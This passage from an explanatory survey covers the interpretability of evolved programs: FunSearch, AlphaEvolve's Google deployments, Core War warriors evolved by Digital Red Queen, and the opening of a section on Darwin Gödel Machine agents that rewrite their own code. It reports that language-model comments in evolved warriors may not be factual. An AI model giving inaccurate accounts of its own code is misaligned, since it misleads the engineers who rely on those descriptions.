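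BestFit, however, was an easy rule to beat because it has no information about future items, whereas the evolved rules had adapted to one distribution. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier research on online packing for these particular distributions, so nobody may have tried to design a special rule for them. They also looked at papers citing the FunSearch work, which numbered 744 by October 2025, and found none that built on the evolved rules. They take this as a bad sign for interpretability, but they also argue that these distributions had attracted little interest before. If so, researchers had little reason to reuse the rules, however clear they were.

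Much of the disagreement comes from different standards of interpretability. c14 is certainly easier to read than a list of where 5,000 items went, which is roughly what Romera-Paredes and colleagues claimed. But a reader can't predict c14's choices from its code, much less explain why they work. A reader can do both with c12, which came from the same system, so the use of a language model doesn't determine whether the resulting code is interpretable.

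### A symmetry in the code

FunSearch's results in combinatorics are better evidence that reading evolved code can lead to new ideas. In the cap set problem, a vector is a row of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a set of these vectors with no three on a line, meaning that no three add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. Mathematicians want to know how fast the largest possible cap set grows as n increases. For large n its size is roughly Cⁿ, and they knew that C lay between 2.2180 and 2.756.

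One way to raise the lower bound is to construct an admissible set, a collection of vectors that specifies how to combine small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch evolved a function that gives every vector a priority, and a skeleton program added vectors in that order, skipping any that would make the set inadmissible. For vectors of 12 digits, seven of them nonzero, this produced a complete admissible set of 792 vectors and raised the bound to 2.2184.

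Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the function and noticed that it treats the 12 positions as four groups of three. It compares the digit in each position only with those four and eight places away, so rotating the three digits within a group leaves the priority unchanged. The admissible set could still have lacked this symmetry, because the skeleton might have skipped some vectors and kept their rotations, so they checked the set directly and found that it was symmetric too.

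They changed the skeleton to search only for sets with this symmetry, which left far fewer possibilities. A member of the team recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that the search soon found much larger sets. The largest had 237,984 vectors of 24 digits and raised the bound to 2.2202. The total gain of 0.0022 is tiny compared with the remaining gap, but it was the largest improvement in 20 years.

The researchers saw the pattern most easily in a version of the function that they had evolved further, using a fitness function meant to make it easier to interpret. This fitness function deducted a millionth of a point for every vector that stayed out of the set despite having a higher priority than some member. They reasoned that a function would be clearer if its priorities matched the finished set and left less for the skeleton to filter out. There are 3¹², or 531,441, vectors of 12 digits, so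 the deductions could never add up to a whole point, and giving up a member of the set for the sake of clarity could never raise the score.

The new function was longer than the old one but showed more plainly which digits it compared. The method automatically selected for something closer to clarity than length is, though only the researchers judged the result, and only in one case. The method also depends on the skeleton, since it measures how well the priorities describe the set. The equivalent for c14 isn't obvious.

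Reading the code also helped with an ordinary cap set. FunSearch found one with 512 eight-digit vectors, beating the previous record of 496, though it did so in only 4 of 140 runs. The researchers first noticed that the first 128 vectors in the output contained no zeros. These were half of all the vectors without zeros, and the researchers found a clue to which half in the code. It checks whether the digits in certain mirrored positions match, and the set turned out to include exactly those vectors without zeros that had at least two matches. By going back and forth between the code and the vectors, they worked out an explicit construction of the whole set from four groups of 128. This construction resembles a known one for six digits.

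Davis, who is sceptical of FunSearch in general, considers the discovery of the symmetry its most interesting result. He gives 99.99 percent of the credit to Jordan Ellenberg, the team's expert on cap sets, but agrees that the discovery required readable code.

Ellenberg and his colleagues needed to explain only one feature of the function, which was visible in the way the code selects digits and which they could check exactly on a finished set. They give no reason for other parts of the function, such as the constant 6.3 and the powers of 0.98. The threshold in c14 was harder to find because it comes from the combined effect of a formula, the order of the bins and the sizes of the items that arrive.

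## Evolved code in Google's production systems

Google runs evolved code in its data centres, so its engineers have had to decide which evolved programs to trust. The code came from AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the system and its first deployments in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The gains they report for Google's systems are the company's own figures, which outsiders cannot check.

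### From one function to whole files

AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files of hundreds of lines in any programming language, whereas FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to about 20 lines. An engineer uses comments to mark the parts of the file that may change, and the rest stays fixed as the skeleton. The language model usually proposes replacements for particular blocks of code instead of rewriting the whole file. Each change therefore looks like the patches programmers already review, and it often includes a comment about its purpose.

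Two language models write the variants. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and supplies most of the ideas, while the larger, slower Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies occasional better ones. Their prompts contain earlier programs with their scores, and engineers can add equations or research papers. FunSearch needed millions of samples from its model, but AlphaEvolve can work with thousands, which makes it practical to spend around 100 hours of computing time testing one program. On a matrix problem, Novikov and colleagues tried removing evolution, the larger model, the extra context and the freedom to change the whole file, one at a time, and the results got worse in every case.

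The fitness function can also return several scores. This often helped even when the researchers cared about only one of them, perhaps because programs that do well on different measures are built differently and give the models more varied examples. One of the scores can be a language model's grade for simplicity. But that grade may not match how simple people find the code, and EvoSpeak's mistaken descriptions are a reason to check it against human readers.

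### A scheduling rule short enough to print

Borg, the system that manages Google's data centres, assigns each incoming job to a machine. A machine that has run out of memory can't take more jobs even if half its processors are idle, and Google calls such idle capacity stranded. Assigning jobs resembles online bin packing, except that each item has two sizes, one for processing power (CPU) and one for memory.

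Borg first finds the machines that can run the job, and a function then scores them. AlphaEvolve started from the function already in use and evolved this replacement:

```
def alpha_evolve_score(required, free):
  cpu_residual = required.cpu / free.cpu
  mem_residual = required.mem / free.mem
  return -1.0 * (cpu_residual + mem_residual +
                 mem_residual / cpu_residual +
                 cpu_residual / mem_residual)
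```

Borg assigns the job to the machine with the highest score, although other objectives also affect the choice. During evolution, a simulator tested each candidate on past workloads. The engineers then tested the winner on recent workloads that the search had not used, found that it beat the existing function, and installed it across the fleet. According to Novikov and colleagues, measurements after the installation confirmed the simulator's results, and the function recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources.

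They had also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to make these choices. They say the evolved function performed better, without giving figures, and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Anyone can test part of this claim, because the function is short enough to work through by hand.

The variable names are a bad start. A residual is normally what remains, but `cpu_residual` is the share of the machine's free CPU that the job would use up. A reader who trusted the name would conclude that the function favours machines with little left over. In fact it favours machines with plenty, as a job that needs 4 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory shows:

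| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | Share of cores used | Share of memory used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 GB | 100% | 100% | −4.00 |
| B | 8 | 16 GB | 50% | 50% | −3.00 |
| C | 16 | 16 GB | 25% | 50% | −3.25 |
| D | 40 | 80 GB | 10% | 10% | −2.20 |
| E | 5 | 80 GB | 80% | 10% | −9.03 |

The last two terms of the formula measure imbalance. A number plus its reciprocal is smallest, at 2, when the number is 1, so these terms lower the score least when the job takes equal shares of both resources. The job would leave machine E with 72 gigabytes of free memory but only one free core, and the function ranks E far below the others. If one share is more than about 3.7 times the other, the score is always below −4, the worst score a perfectly balanced machine can get. A reader can prove such facts from the formula in a few minutes, but could hardly do so from the weights of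 a neural network.

The first two terms are harder to explain. They favour the emptiest machine, so D scores highest, and A scores lower than C even though the job would fill A exactly. By contrast, the best rules for ordinary bin packing took an exact fit whenever they could. Perhaps exact fits are too rare in Google's data centres to matter, or room for later jobs is worth more, but the code doesn't contain the reason. By the definition of interpretable used for the other cases, the function only partly qualifies, because engineers can predict its choices but can't fully explain them.

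It would also be fairly easy to reuse. It scores one machine at a time, so the order of the list can't change a score as it did in c14, and it uses only ratios, so a change of units makes no difference. It has an unwritten condition that every job must ask for some memory, because otherwise it would divide by zero. The 0.7 percent gain was measured on Google's mixture of jobs and machines, so another company would have to measure the gain for itself.

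Borg's design limits the damage a bad function could do. The function only ranks machines that Borg has already approved, so it could waste capacity but not send a job to a machine that can't run it.

### Kernels, circuits and compiled code

The second deployment was safe because of a similar limit. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPU chips, using small specialised programs called kernels. One important kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, because the whole matrices don't fit into the chip's fastest memory. Small tiles waste time on moving data, and large ones may not fit. The best size depends on the shapes of the matrices. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the tiles, and AlphaEvolve evolved a new one.

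The fitness function was the kernel's running time on real TPUs. The researchers collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, evolved the rule on half of them and tested it on the rest. Novikov and colleagues report that the new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. Google has put the rule into production. It chooses only how to divide the work, so a poor choice slows the kernel but doesn't make the result wrong. Novikov and colleagues don't include the rule in their paper, so nobody outside Google can tell whether it is as easy to follow as the scheduling function.

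The third change was to an arithmetic circuit written in Verilog, a language that other software translates into logic gates. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly and included the change in a forthcoming chip. Novikov and colleagues give no figure for the saving in area or power. They acknowledge that software used later in the design process found the same improvement independently, so the chip might have had it anyway. They see the main benefit as hardware engineers being able to read the proposal in the language they normally use.

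Engineers could be more confident that these bits were unnecessary than Thompson ever was about his cells, because the logic of a conventional digital circuit determines its output and designers can check that two versions always produce the same output.

AlphaEvolve also edited compiler-generated code for FlashAttention, a method for the central calculation in language models. The code was in an intermediate form meant for debugging, not editing. The edits made the kernel 32 percent faster and the steps around it 15 percent faster. Unlike a new tile size, they could have changed the kernel's output, so the system compared every variant with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Novikov and colleagues present this as an experiment and don't claim that the code entered production.

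### Deployments in 2026

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a May progress report, describes the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, says in the report that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of chips. The circuit sounds quite different from the simple rewrite of 2025. Engineers can check that a circuit computes the right function even if they find its design counterintuitive, but the report neither shows the circuit nor describes the checks.

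The other new examples are closer to the scheduling rule. AlphaEvolve found better policies for deciding what a cache should discard, in two days instead of months. It also improved the rules by which Spanner, Google's distributed database, merges its files, which reduced the data written to storage for each request by 20 percent. In both cases, a poor decision should waste time or storage but not change the data. Google DeepMind also credits AlphaEvolve with "insights" for compiler strategies that shrank software by nearly 9 percent, but that wording leaves it unclear whether engineers used the evolved code or only its ideas.

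Other companies can now run AlphaEvolve. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for Google Cloud customers in December 2025, and general release followed in July 2026. The payment company Klarna reportedly doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and FM Logistic improved its delivery routes by 10.4 percent. Google reported these figures too, without including the code that produced them.

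According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, customers should supply code that already works correctly and must specify the performance measures. They can then compare the new program with the original, as in genetic improvement.

### Forty-eight multiplications

One of AlphaEvolve's results is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices with 48 multiplications. Anyone with a computer can prove it correct, without relying on Google's word or on a sample of tests. The faster training kernel doesn't use this method and still multiplies matrices in the same way as before.

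The usual method of multiplying two matrices takes 8 multiplications if they are 2 by 2 and 64 if they are 4 by 4. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with 7. A 4 by 4 matrix is a 2 by 2 grid of 2 by 2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks, and again inside them, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48. When it is applied repeatedly to larger matrices, the number of multiplications grows by a factor of 48 instead of 49 each time the matrices become four times as wide.

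That is a small gain, but Novikov and colleagues describe it as the first in 56 years for ordinary number systems. Researchers had already reached 47 multiplications in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and other shorter methods existed but couldn't be applied to matrix blocks. The gain may not have been the first, because *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) mentions an earlier announcement of a similar result.

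AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for methods like the one with 48 products, not the products themselves. The program starts from random numbers and gradually adjusts them. The researchers scored each version by how few multiplications its methods needed and how often it found the best one. After 15 mutations, the program had gained several kinds of random noise, a limit on large values and a penalty for numbers that are not multiples of 0.5.

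The code has readable names and comments, but part of that penalty doesn't do what its comment suggests. The coefficients are complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and one term penalises only the part that is closer to a multiple of a half. A coefficient with a real part of 0.5 and an imaginary part of 0.3 therefore gets no penalty from this term, though another term does penalise it. Whether or not this was a mistake, it can't make the final method wrong, because the proof concerns only the 48 products, not the program that found them.

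Strassen's method is small enough to show how the proof works. Write a₁₁, a₁₂ and so on for the entries of the first matrix, and b₁₁, b₁₂ and so on for those of the second. Two of his seven products are

(a₁₁ + a₁₂) × b₂₂ and a₁₁ × (b₁₂ − b₂₂).

He adds them to get the top-right entry of the answer. Multiplying out gives a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂ + a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂. The first and last terms cancel, leaving a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is the definition of that entry. The other three entries work out the same way, for any choice of numbers.

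Two 4 by 4 matrices have 16 × 16 = 256 possible products of an entry from the first and an entry from the second, and their matrix product has 16 entries. After cancellation, each of the 256 products must appear in each of those 16 entries either once or not at all, which gives 4,096 conditions to check. AlphaEvolve's evaluation rounds the coefficients to whole or half numbers, so a computer can do the arithmetic exactly. If all the conditions hold, the method is correct for every pair of 4 by 4 matrices.

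A finite number of checks can verify the matrix multiplication algorithm for every input, as with Hillis's sorting network. But verifying all 4,096 conditions would not explain why 48 products are enough or show whether 47 would be. Mathematicians don't know the smallest possible number of products even for 3 by 3 matrices. Engineers can only measure how well the scheduling function performs, because it has no exact definition of a right answer.

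### Rewriting the method for other number systems

AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real numbers. This is a practical drawback because multiplying two complex numbers usually takes three or four multiplications of real numbers.

Dumas and colleagues removed the complex numbers by altering the existing 48-product method instead of searching for a new one. If A and B are the matrices to be multiplied and V is any invertible matrix, then (A × V) × (V⁻¹ × B) equals A × B, because V and V⁻¹ cancel. Applying the method to the altered matrices therefore gives a different set of 48 products that is just as correct. They found a change of this kind that turns every coefficient into an ordinary fraction, and they report that their version works in any number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0.

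Dumas and colleagues looked for patterns in the 48 products to find a change of coordinates that would remove the complex numbers. They identified 32 symmetries, transformations that turn the products into one another and leave the method as a whole unchanged. The products fall into one family of 16 and another of 32, and the symmetries can generate each family from a single member. Two products and four basic symmetries are therefore enough to rebuild the complete list. The researchers had to check only those products and symmetries to be sure that a change of coordinates removed the complex numbers everywhere.

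This description is much shorter than 48 separate formulas, and it made the method easier to adapt, but it still falls short of an explanation. Dumas and colleagues say that little is known about such symmetries and that their origins remain unclear.

Counting only multiplications also leaves out additions. Done directly, the fractional version takes 48 multiplications and 1,216 other operations, many of which are repeated. Dumas and colleagues used a program that calculates shared sums only once. For large matrices of width n, the total is about 10.8 × n^2.79 operations, and a further variant reduces the 10.8 to 7. They applied the same approach to another AlphaEvolve method, which multiplies a 3 by 4 matrix by a 4 by 7 one, and again replaced the complex numbers with fractions.

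The proof assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers normally round. Two methods that are both correct in exact arithmetic can accumulate different rounding errors, and mathematicians can use the same changes of coordinates to reduce these errors. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) offers a version of the 48-multiplication method designed to reduce them.

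### Choosing the simplest program that fits

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors. They made simplicity part of the search, whereas Dumas and colleagues simplified an evolved result afterwards.

Wang and colleagues took their human data from an earlier experiment in which 411 people played up to 300 rounds against one of 15 simple computer opponents. They had four language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B) play 300 games each against the same opponents. For each kind of player, AlphaEvolve evolved Python functions that take the latest moves and result and give a probability for each possible next move. The researchers scored each function on how much probability it gave to the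 player's actual moves and on its Halstead effort, a software engineering measure that estimates how hard a program is to understand and write.

Halstead effort depends on a program's operators, such as plus signs, and its operands, the variables and constants they act on. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of different operators and operands, and N₁ and N₂ are the totals including repeats, then

effort = (n₁ ÷ 2) × (N₂ ÷ n₂) × (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(n₁ + n₂)

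Tree C, the small program that computed x² + 1 in a roundabout way, scores much worse than the plain version:

| Program | n₁ | N₁ | n₂ | N₂ | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x · x + x ÷ x | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 84 |
| x · x + 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15 |

A search that counted effort as well as errors would prefer the second. But the formula counts symbols without regard to their meaning, so correcting the name `cpu_residual` in Google's scheduling function would not change the function's score. The formula would also add little for the puzzling last step of c14, which is a single subtraction.

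AlphaEvolve produced many programs that predicted about equally well but differed greatly in complexity, so Wang and colleagues chose a simpler program that predicted nearly as well as the best. They first discarded every program that another beat on prediction or simplicity without doing worse on the other. From the rest, they chose the simplest program whose prediction score on separate games was within 0.005 of the best. This gave up very little accuracy, since random guessing scores 0.333 and the program chosen for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491. The best-fitting evolved programs had predicted at least as well as a neural network.

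The chosen programs share a basic design. Each keeps a table of how well its moves have paid off and a record of what the opponent tends to do. The program for humans records only how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models record how often one move follows another, and the one for GPT 5.1 looks back two moves. If an opponent usually cycles through rock, paper and scissors, simple counts come out equal and don't reveal the pattern, while the Gemini programs' records would show that paper tends to follow rock. The program for humans can still learn to win, because its table of payoffs takes the previous round into account.

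This difference may explain why the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did and found their opponents' patterns sooner. Wang and colleagues asked a language model to list the ideas in the other good programs for humans and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of those that fitted well also kept a record of the opponent, so that feature doesn't seem to result from which program they chose. They did not test whether people find programs with low Halstead effort easier to understand, and they removed some of the comments by hand before publishing the code.

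Google's scheduling function is the code that ranks the machines, so anyone who understands it knows how the machines are ranked. The rock-paper-scissors programs only imitate their players, and a different program might make the same predictions. Wang and colleagues therefore treat these programs as hypotheses about how people and language models choose their moves, and suggest looking inside the language models for signs of the same mechanisms.

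## Evolved fighting programs in Core War

Core War is a programming game that D. G. Jones and A. K. Dewdney introduced in 1984. Unlike Google's scheduling function, whose code stays the same while it runs, Core War programs can overwrite themselves and each other, so a printed listing shows only a program's starting code. People have been evolving programs for the game since at least the 1990s, and researchers have recently used a language model to do so.

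Players call the programs warriors. The warriors share a circular memory, usually of 8,000 cells, and each cell holds one instruction in Redcode, a simple assembly language made for the game. A simulator loads the warriors at random positions, and they take turns running one instruction each. A warrior begins with one process, which works through its instructions. It can start more with the instruction SPL, but all its processes share its turns. A process that runs a DAT instruction dies, and a warrior loses when it has no processes left. According to *CodeClash* (2025), the battle is a draw if no warrior has lost by the time limit.

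The usual way to attack is to put a DAT where an opponent will run it. *The Garden* (Andersen, 2001) describes the common strategies. Bombers scatter DATs blindly through memory, scanners look for an opponent before they attack, and papers copy themselves to many places. The simplest warrior, the imp, is the single instruction `MOV 0, 1`, which copies itself into the next cell and then runs the copy. When an imp passes over another warrior, that warrior's processes start running the imp's instruction instead of the code in their original listing.

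### A three-line program that rewrites itself

A small bomber shows why even a warrior's own author can misread it:

```
ADD #5, 1
MOV 2, 2
JMP -2
```

Redcode counts addresses from the current cell. Line 1 adds 5 to the second number in line 2. Line 2 copies the cell two places ahead, which is the empty cell just after the program, to the cell two places ahead. Line 3 jumps back to line 1.

Line 1 always changes line 2 before line 2 runs, but a reader might delete line 2 as an intron because, as written, it copies a cell onto itself.

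| Pass | Line 2 when it runs | Cell it overwrites (line 1 is cell 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `MOV 2, 7` | 9 |
| 2 | `MOV 2, 12` | 14 |
| 3 | `MOV 2, 17` | 19 |

Empty cells contain DAT, so the program bombs every fifth cell. Line 2 never runs in the form shown in the listing. The backward pass that removes structural introns from register programs would not help here, because it assumes that instructions write only to registers, and Core War instructions can write to code.

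The program never bombs itself, because the memory has 8,000 cells, a multiple of 5, and the bombs land in the same cells on every trip around it. If a mutation changes the 5 to a 6, the program puts a DAT over its own line 2 on pass 1,333 and dies on the next pass. The unmutated program would do the same on pass 1,638 in a memory of 8,192 cells. The memory size doesn't appear in the program's three lines, so an engineer who wanted to reuse it would have to work out that the size must be a multiple of 5, or discover this by testing.

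### Warriors evolved without language models

David Andersen evolved warriors with ordinary mutation and crossover, and scored them in battles against human-written programs and each other. He prints one with ten instructions, of which only three matter: two SPLs and a MOV that does the bombing. The other seven are effectively introns. In a descendant twenty generations later, the bombing loop had moved closer to the beginning of the program and worked much faster.

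That MOV uses an addressing mode that reads a number stored in another cell and then adds one to it. A single instruction can therefore drop a bomb and move the target along, which took two lines in the example above. Andersen found that evolution started from noticeably better warriors when such modes were available. These modes also make the code harder to follow, because the number that determines the target can be far from the instruction that uses it. In this warrior, it is 109 cells ahead of the MOV.

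Removing the introns wouldn't be enough to make a warrior clear. *141527-2996-ned-nano-eve78*, by bvowk, was made for a small version of the game that allows only five instructions, and its label says "No humans were used in the creation of this warrior". These are its first three lines:

```
spl.i #-30, >21
mov.i *-12, {0
mov.i >-29, {-2
```

Line 1 starts a new process at line 1 itself and does not use the −30 stored in it. Line 3 uses that number as working memory. Each time line 3 runs, it lowers the number by one, then counts that far from line 1 to find the cell it will overwrite. A knockout that replaced line 1 with an instruction full of zeros would also change where line 3 writes, so the experimenter would have to keep the numbers and disable only the operation.

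According to Andersen, no evolved warrior had scored more than 100 out of 300 points on the Wilkies benchmark, a series of battles against 12 human-written warriors. Most decent human-written warriors did so easily. Later systems produced strong warriors for very small memories, but most didn't scale well to the full game.

### How Digital Red Queen evolves champions

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), from MIT and the company Sakana AI, used a language model to write the variants. They named their system after a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting just to keep up with their competitors. The system starts with one warrior and evolves a second to defeat it. It then evolves a third to do well against both, and so on. Each round's champion joins the opponents for later rounds and, unlike Hillis's parasites, never changes after that.

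Within a round, the system keeps an archive of different kinds of warrior. The archive is a grid, with the number of processes a warrior starts on one axis and the amount of memory it touches on the other. Each square holds only the best warrior found so far with that combination. The search repeats four steps:

1. Pick a warrior at random from the archive.
2. Give its code to the language model, with a short Redcode manual, and ask for a change that might improve it.
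3. Run the new warrior in battles and measure its fitness, its processes and its use of memory.
4. Put it in the matching square if that square is empty or holds a worse warrior.

A poor warrior with an unusual approach can survive because it competes only with others in its square. When Kumar and colleagues put every warrior in a single square, the search did significantly worse.

The fitness function rewards both survival and killing. In a battle between N warriors, N points are spread evenly over time, and the warriors still alive at each step share that step's points equally. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the loser 0.5. If both survive to the end, they get 1 each. The researchers averaged each score over 20 battles of up to 80,000 steps, with random starting positions.

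The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which was already old by 2026, but larger models gave no significant improvement in preliminary tests. It received only the code it was to change, with no record of the battles, so any knowledge of what worked had to come from selection or from its training.

### Specialists and generalists

Kumar and colleagues first tried a single round, with a separate 1,000-step search against each of 294 human-written warriors. For 96.3 percent of these opponents, at least one evolved warrior won or drew. But individual evolved warriors defeated or tied only 27.9 percent of the opponents on average. This lower figure is more relevant to someone who wants to pick one program and use it, because the first generously counts a success by any of the evolved warriors.

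Without evolution, the model did much worse. A single warrior it wrote from scratch defeated 1.7 percent of the human-written warriors on average, and the best sets of eight attempts together defeated 22.1 percent. The evolved specialists had overfitted, much as GenProg's patches did, because each was evolved against only one opponent.

The researchers then ran the full system 96 times, each time starting from a different human warrior. They tested the champions against 317 human warriors not used in the search, and defined a champion's generality as the share it defeated or tied. Average generality rose over the rounds, even when each champion had to beat only the one before it. One of the best warriors, Spiral Bomber Optimized v22, defeated 254 of the 317 and tied 14 more. The researchers chose it as a showpiece, so its results aren't typical.

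Keeping more past champions as opponents reduced the number of cycles, in which warrior A defeats B, B defeats C and C defeats A. The system produced 77 percent fewer cycles when it kept up to ten previous champions than when it kept one. Where cycles remain, the latest champion isn't necessarily better than an earlier one, so an engineer would need to know which opponents the champion will face.

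### Similar results from different code

Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, a web page about the work, concludes that the 96 runs converged in what their programs did but not in how the code was written. The researchers described each champion's behaviour by its scores against all the human warriors, and these scores varied less between runs as the rounds went on. They described each champion's code by an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model calculates from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. The variation in the embeddings between runs stayed about the same.

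The effect is weak and appears only in the average over many runs. The variation falls roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so each further reduction of the same size takes several times as many rounds as the last. Champions also changed less from round to round as a run went on, but this is partly a result of the method, because adding one opponent makes less difference when there are already many.

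"Behaviour" here means results in battle. A bomber and a paper could defeat the same opponents in different ways and end up with similar lists of scores. The embeddings are also a rough measure. Kumar and colleagues calculated them from the raw source, which presumably included names and comments, so two warriors could use the same method and still appear different. The measurements therefore don't establish that the champions settled on one strategy, or that they carry it out in 96 different ways.

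All 96 runs also used the same language model, and some of the convergence may come from the kinds of warrior that model tends to write. Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, give some reason to suspect this. They ran the same system with four different models that exchanged champions. With about the same total number of requests, the mixed group filled 80.6 percent of the archive's squares, compared with 63.0 percent for single models and 59.0 percent for groups of four copies of one model. Different models evidently tend to write different kinds of warrior. Donaghy and Rastogi did not measure whether their runs converged, so the link to convergence remains a suspicion.

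Even so, an explanation of one champion may not apply to another that has much the same scores but different code. An engineer can't assume that the same line is safe to change in both, or that both will cope with an opponent neither has fought. The same problem arose with the working cores of Langdon's multiplexer trees.

One explanation can sometimes cover programs with different code, as Herrmann and Pallez's two thresholds did for the bin-packing rules. The two researchers found it by studying which bins the rules chose, not just how many they used. The equivalent for Core War would be a step-by-step study of what the champions do in memory, which Kumar and colleagues have only begun. Averaged over 1,920 archives, the fittest warriors started many processes and touched little memory. Among warriors with few processes, those that covered more memory did better. The researchers suggest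 that a warrior with many processes is hard to kill because an opponent has to stop every one. They admit that the averaging isn't strictly justified, since fitness depends on the opponent, and a pattern across archives can't explain why any particular warrior wins.

### Comments written by the model

The language model also wrote comments in the warriors' code, but Kumar and colleagues warn that the comments "may not be factual". They print two warriors with such comments and describe one, Ring Warrior Enhanced v9, as a combination of a replicator and a bomber.

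Selection ignores the comments, and there are other reasons to distrust them. The model may change an instruction but leave the old comment beside it, and every descendant that keeps the line will inherit the mistake. The model's poor results without evolution also suggest that it didn't know Redcode well. Finally, because programs can modify themselves, a comment may fit a line as written but not what the line does when it runs. In the three-line bomber, "copies a cell onto itself" would accurately describe line 2 as written, but the line never does that when the program runs.

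A reader can check a comment in a warrior's code by watching the warrior run. Sakana AI provides a simulator that shows the current instructions around the mouse cursor during a battle and which warrior last changed each cell. If a comment describes a line as a bombing loop, the cells it is supposed to hit should change. Disabling the line is another test, but it requires many battles because random starting positions can decide the outcome of a single battle.

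### Predicting performance from the source

Measuring generality takes a lot of computing time, so Kumar and colleagues tried to predict it from the code. They used a linear predictor, which multiplies each number in a warrior's embedding by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They fitted the weights on some warriors and tested them on others. The best version explained about 46 percent of the variance in generality (R² = 0.461). Its typical error was about 73 percent as large as the error from always guessing the average (√(1 − 0.461) ≈ 0.73).

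The prediction is better than one might expect, because each generality score summarises 317 sets of battles, and changing one instruction can reverse the outcome of any of them. If the prediction proves reliable, a search could use it to discard candidates with low predicted scores before running them.

But the prediction doesn't explain the performance. The numbers in an embedding don't correspond to instructions or strategies, so an engineer can't use a large weight on one of them to find which line matters. The predictor may also be using clues that have no effect in battle. Warriors from the same run could share names, comments and style as well as a similar level of generality, so the predictor could do fairly well by identifying which run a warrior came from.

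Two simple changes would help separate the possibilities. Renaming a warrior and deleting its comments can't affect a battle, but would alter its embedding and perhaps its predicted score. Changing the 5 to a 6 in the three-line bomber makes the program destroy itself, but would probably barely change its embedding. Someone who understood the bomber would predict both effects correctly. The predictor also gives only an overall score, so it doesn't show which opponents a warrior will lose to. Kumar and colleagues hope that studying the embedding model and the weights will eventually reveal what makes good source code, but they haven't yet done this.

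### Evolved strategies in later work

Most follow-up work has focused on improving the warriors. In Donaghy and Rastogi's experiment, all four models produced more general champions in the mixed group than alone, although the gains were often small compared with the variation between runs. Donaghy and Rastogi argue that an archive is easier to interpret than a single champion because people can inspect all of it. That would help someone compare strategies, but they don't analyse any warrior's code, and a larger archive has more code to explain.

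*Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) examines more closely what evolved, in a different adversarial game where a language model modifies programs of 500 to 1,700 lines. The researchers identified tactics that were absent from the starting code, including a search that looks several moves ahead and a rule that locks players into their roles. These tactics are much easier to discuss than a number hidden in an SPL instruction, and probably easier to isolate for a knockout.

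## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

In FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and Digital Red Queen, a language model wrote the variants, and the program that called the model stayed the same. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), that program also evolves. It is a coding agent, and each agent creates new agents by editing copies of its own source code.

A coding agent is a program that gives a language model a programming task, runs the tools the model calls, such as shell commands, and returns the results until the model has finished. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls everything around the model the scaffold. Changing the scaffold is usually faster and easier to reverse than retraining the model. The change is also in ordinary code, which an engineer can read.

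The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the new version will do better. *Goedel Machines* sets out the design and argues that such rewrites would be optimal. In practice, nobody can prove that giving an agent another tool will help it, so the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests instead.

### One round of the search

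The first agent was deliberately simple. It had one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing, creating and overwriting files. Each round of the search has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and its log from a task it failed. It then proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software project.
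3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts a set of programming tasks, and hidden tests determine its score.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

In the first step, an agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

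1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + number of working children)

where the score is the fraction of tasks solved. The first factor favours good agents and the second favours those with few offspring. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 18% |
| Q | 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 51% |
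| R | 50% | 5 | 0.083 | 31% |

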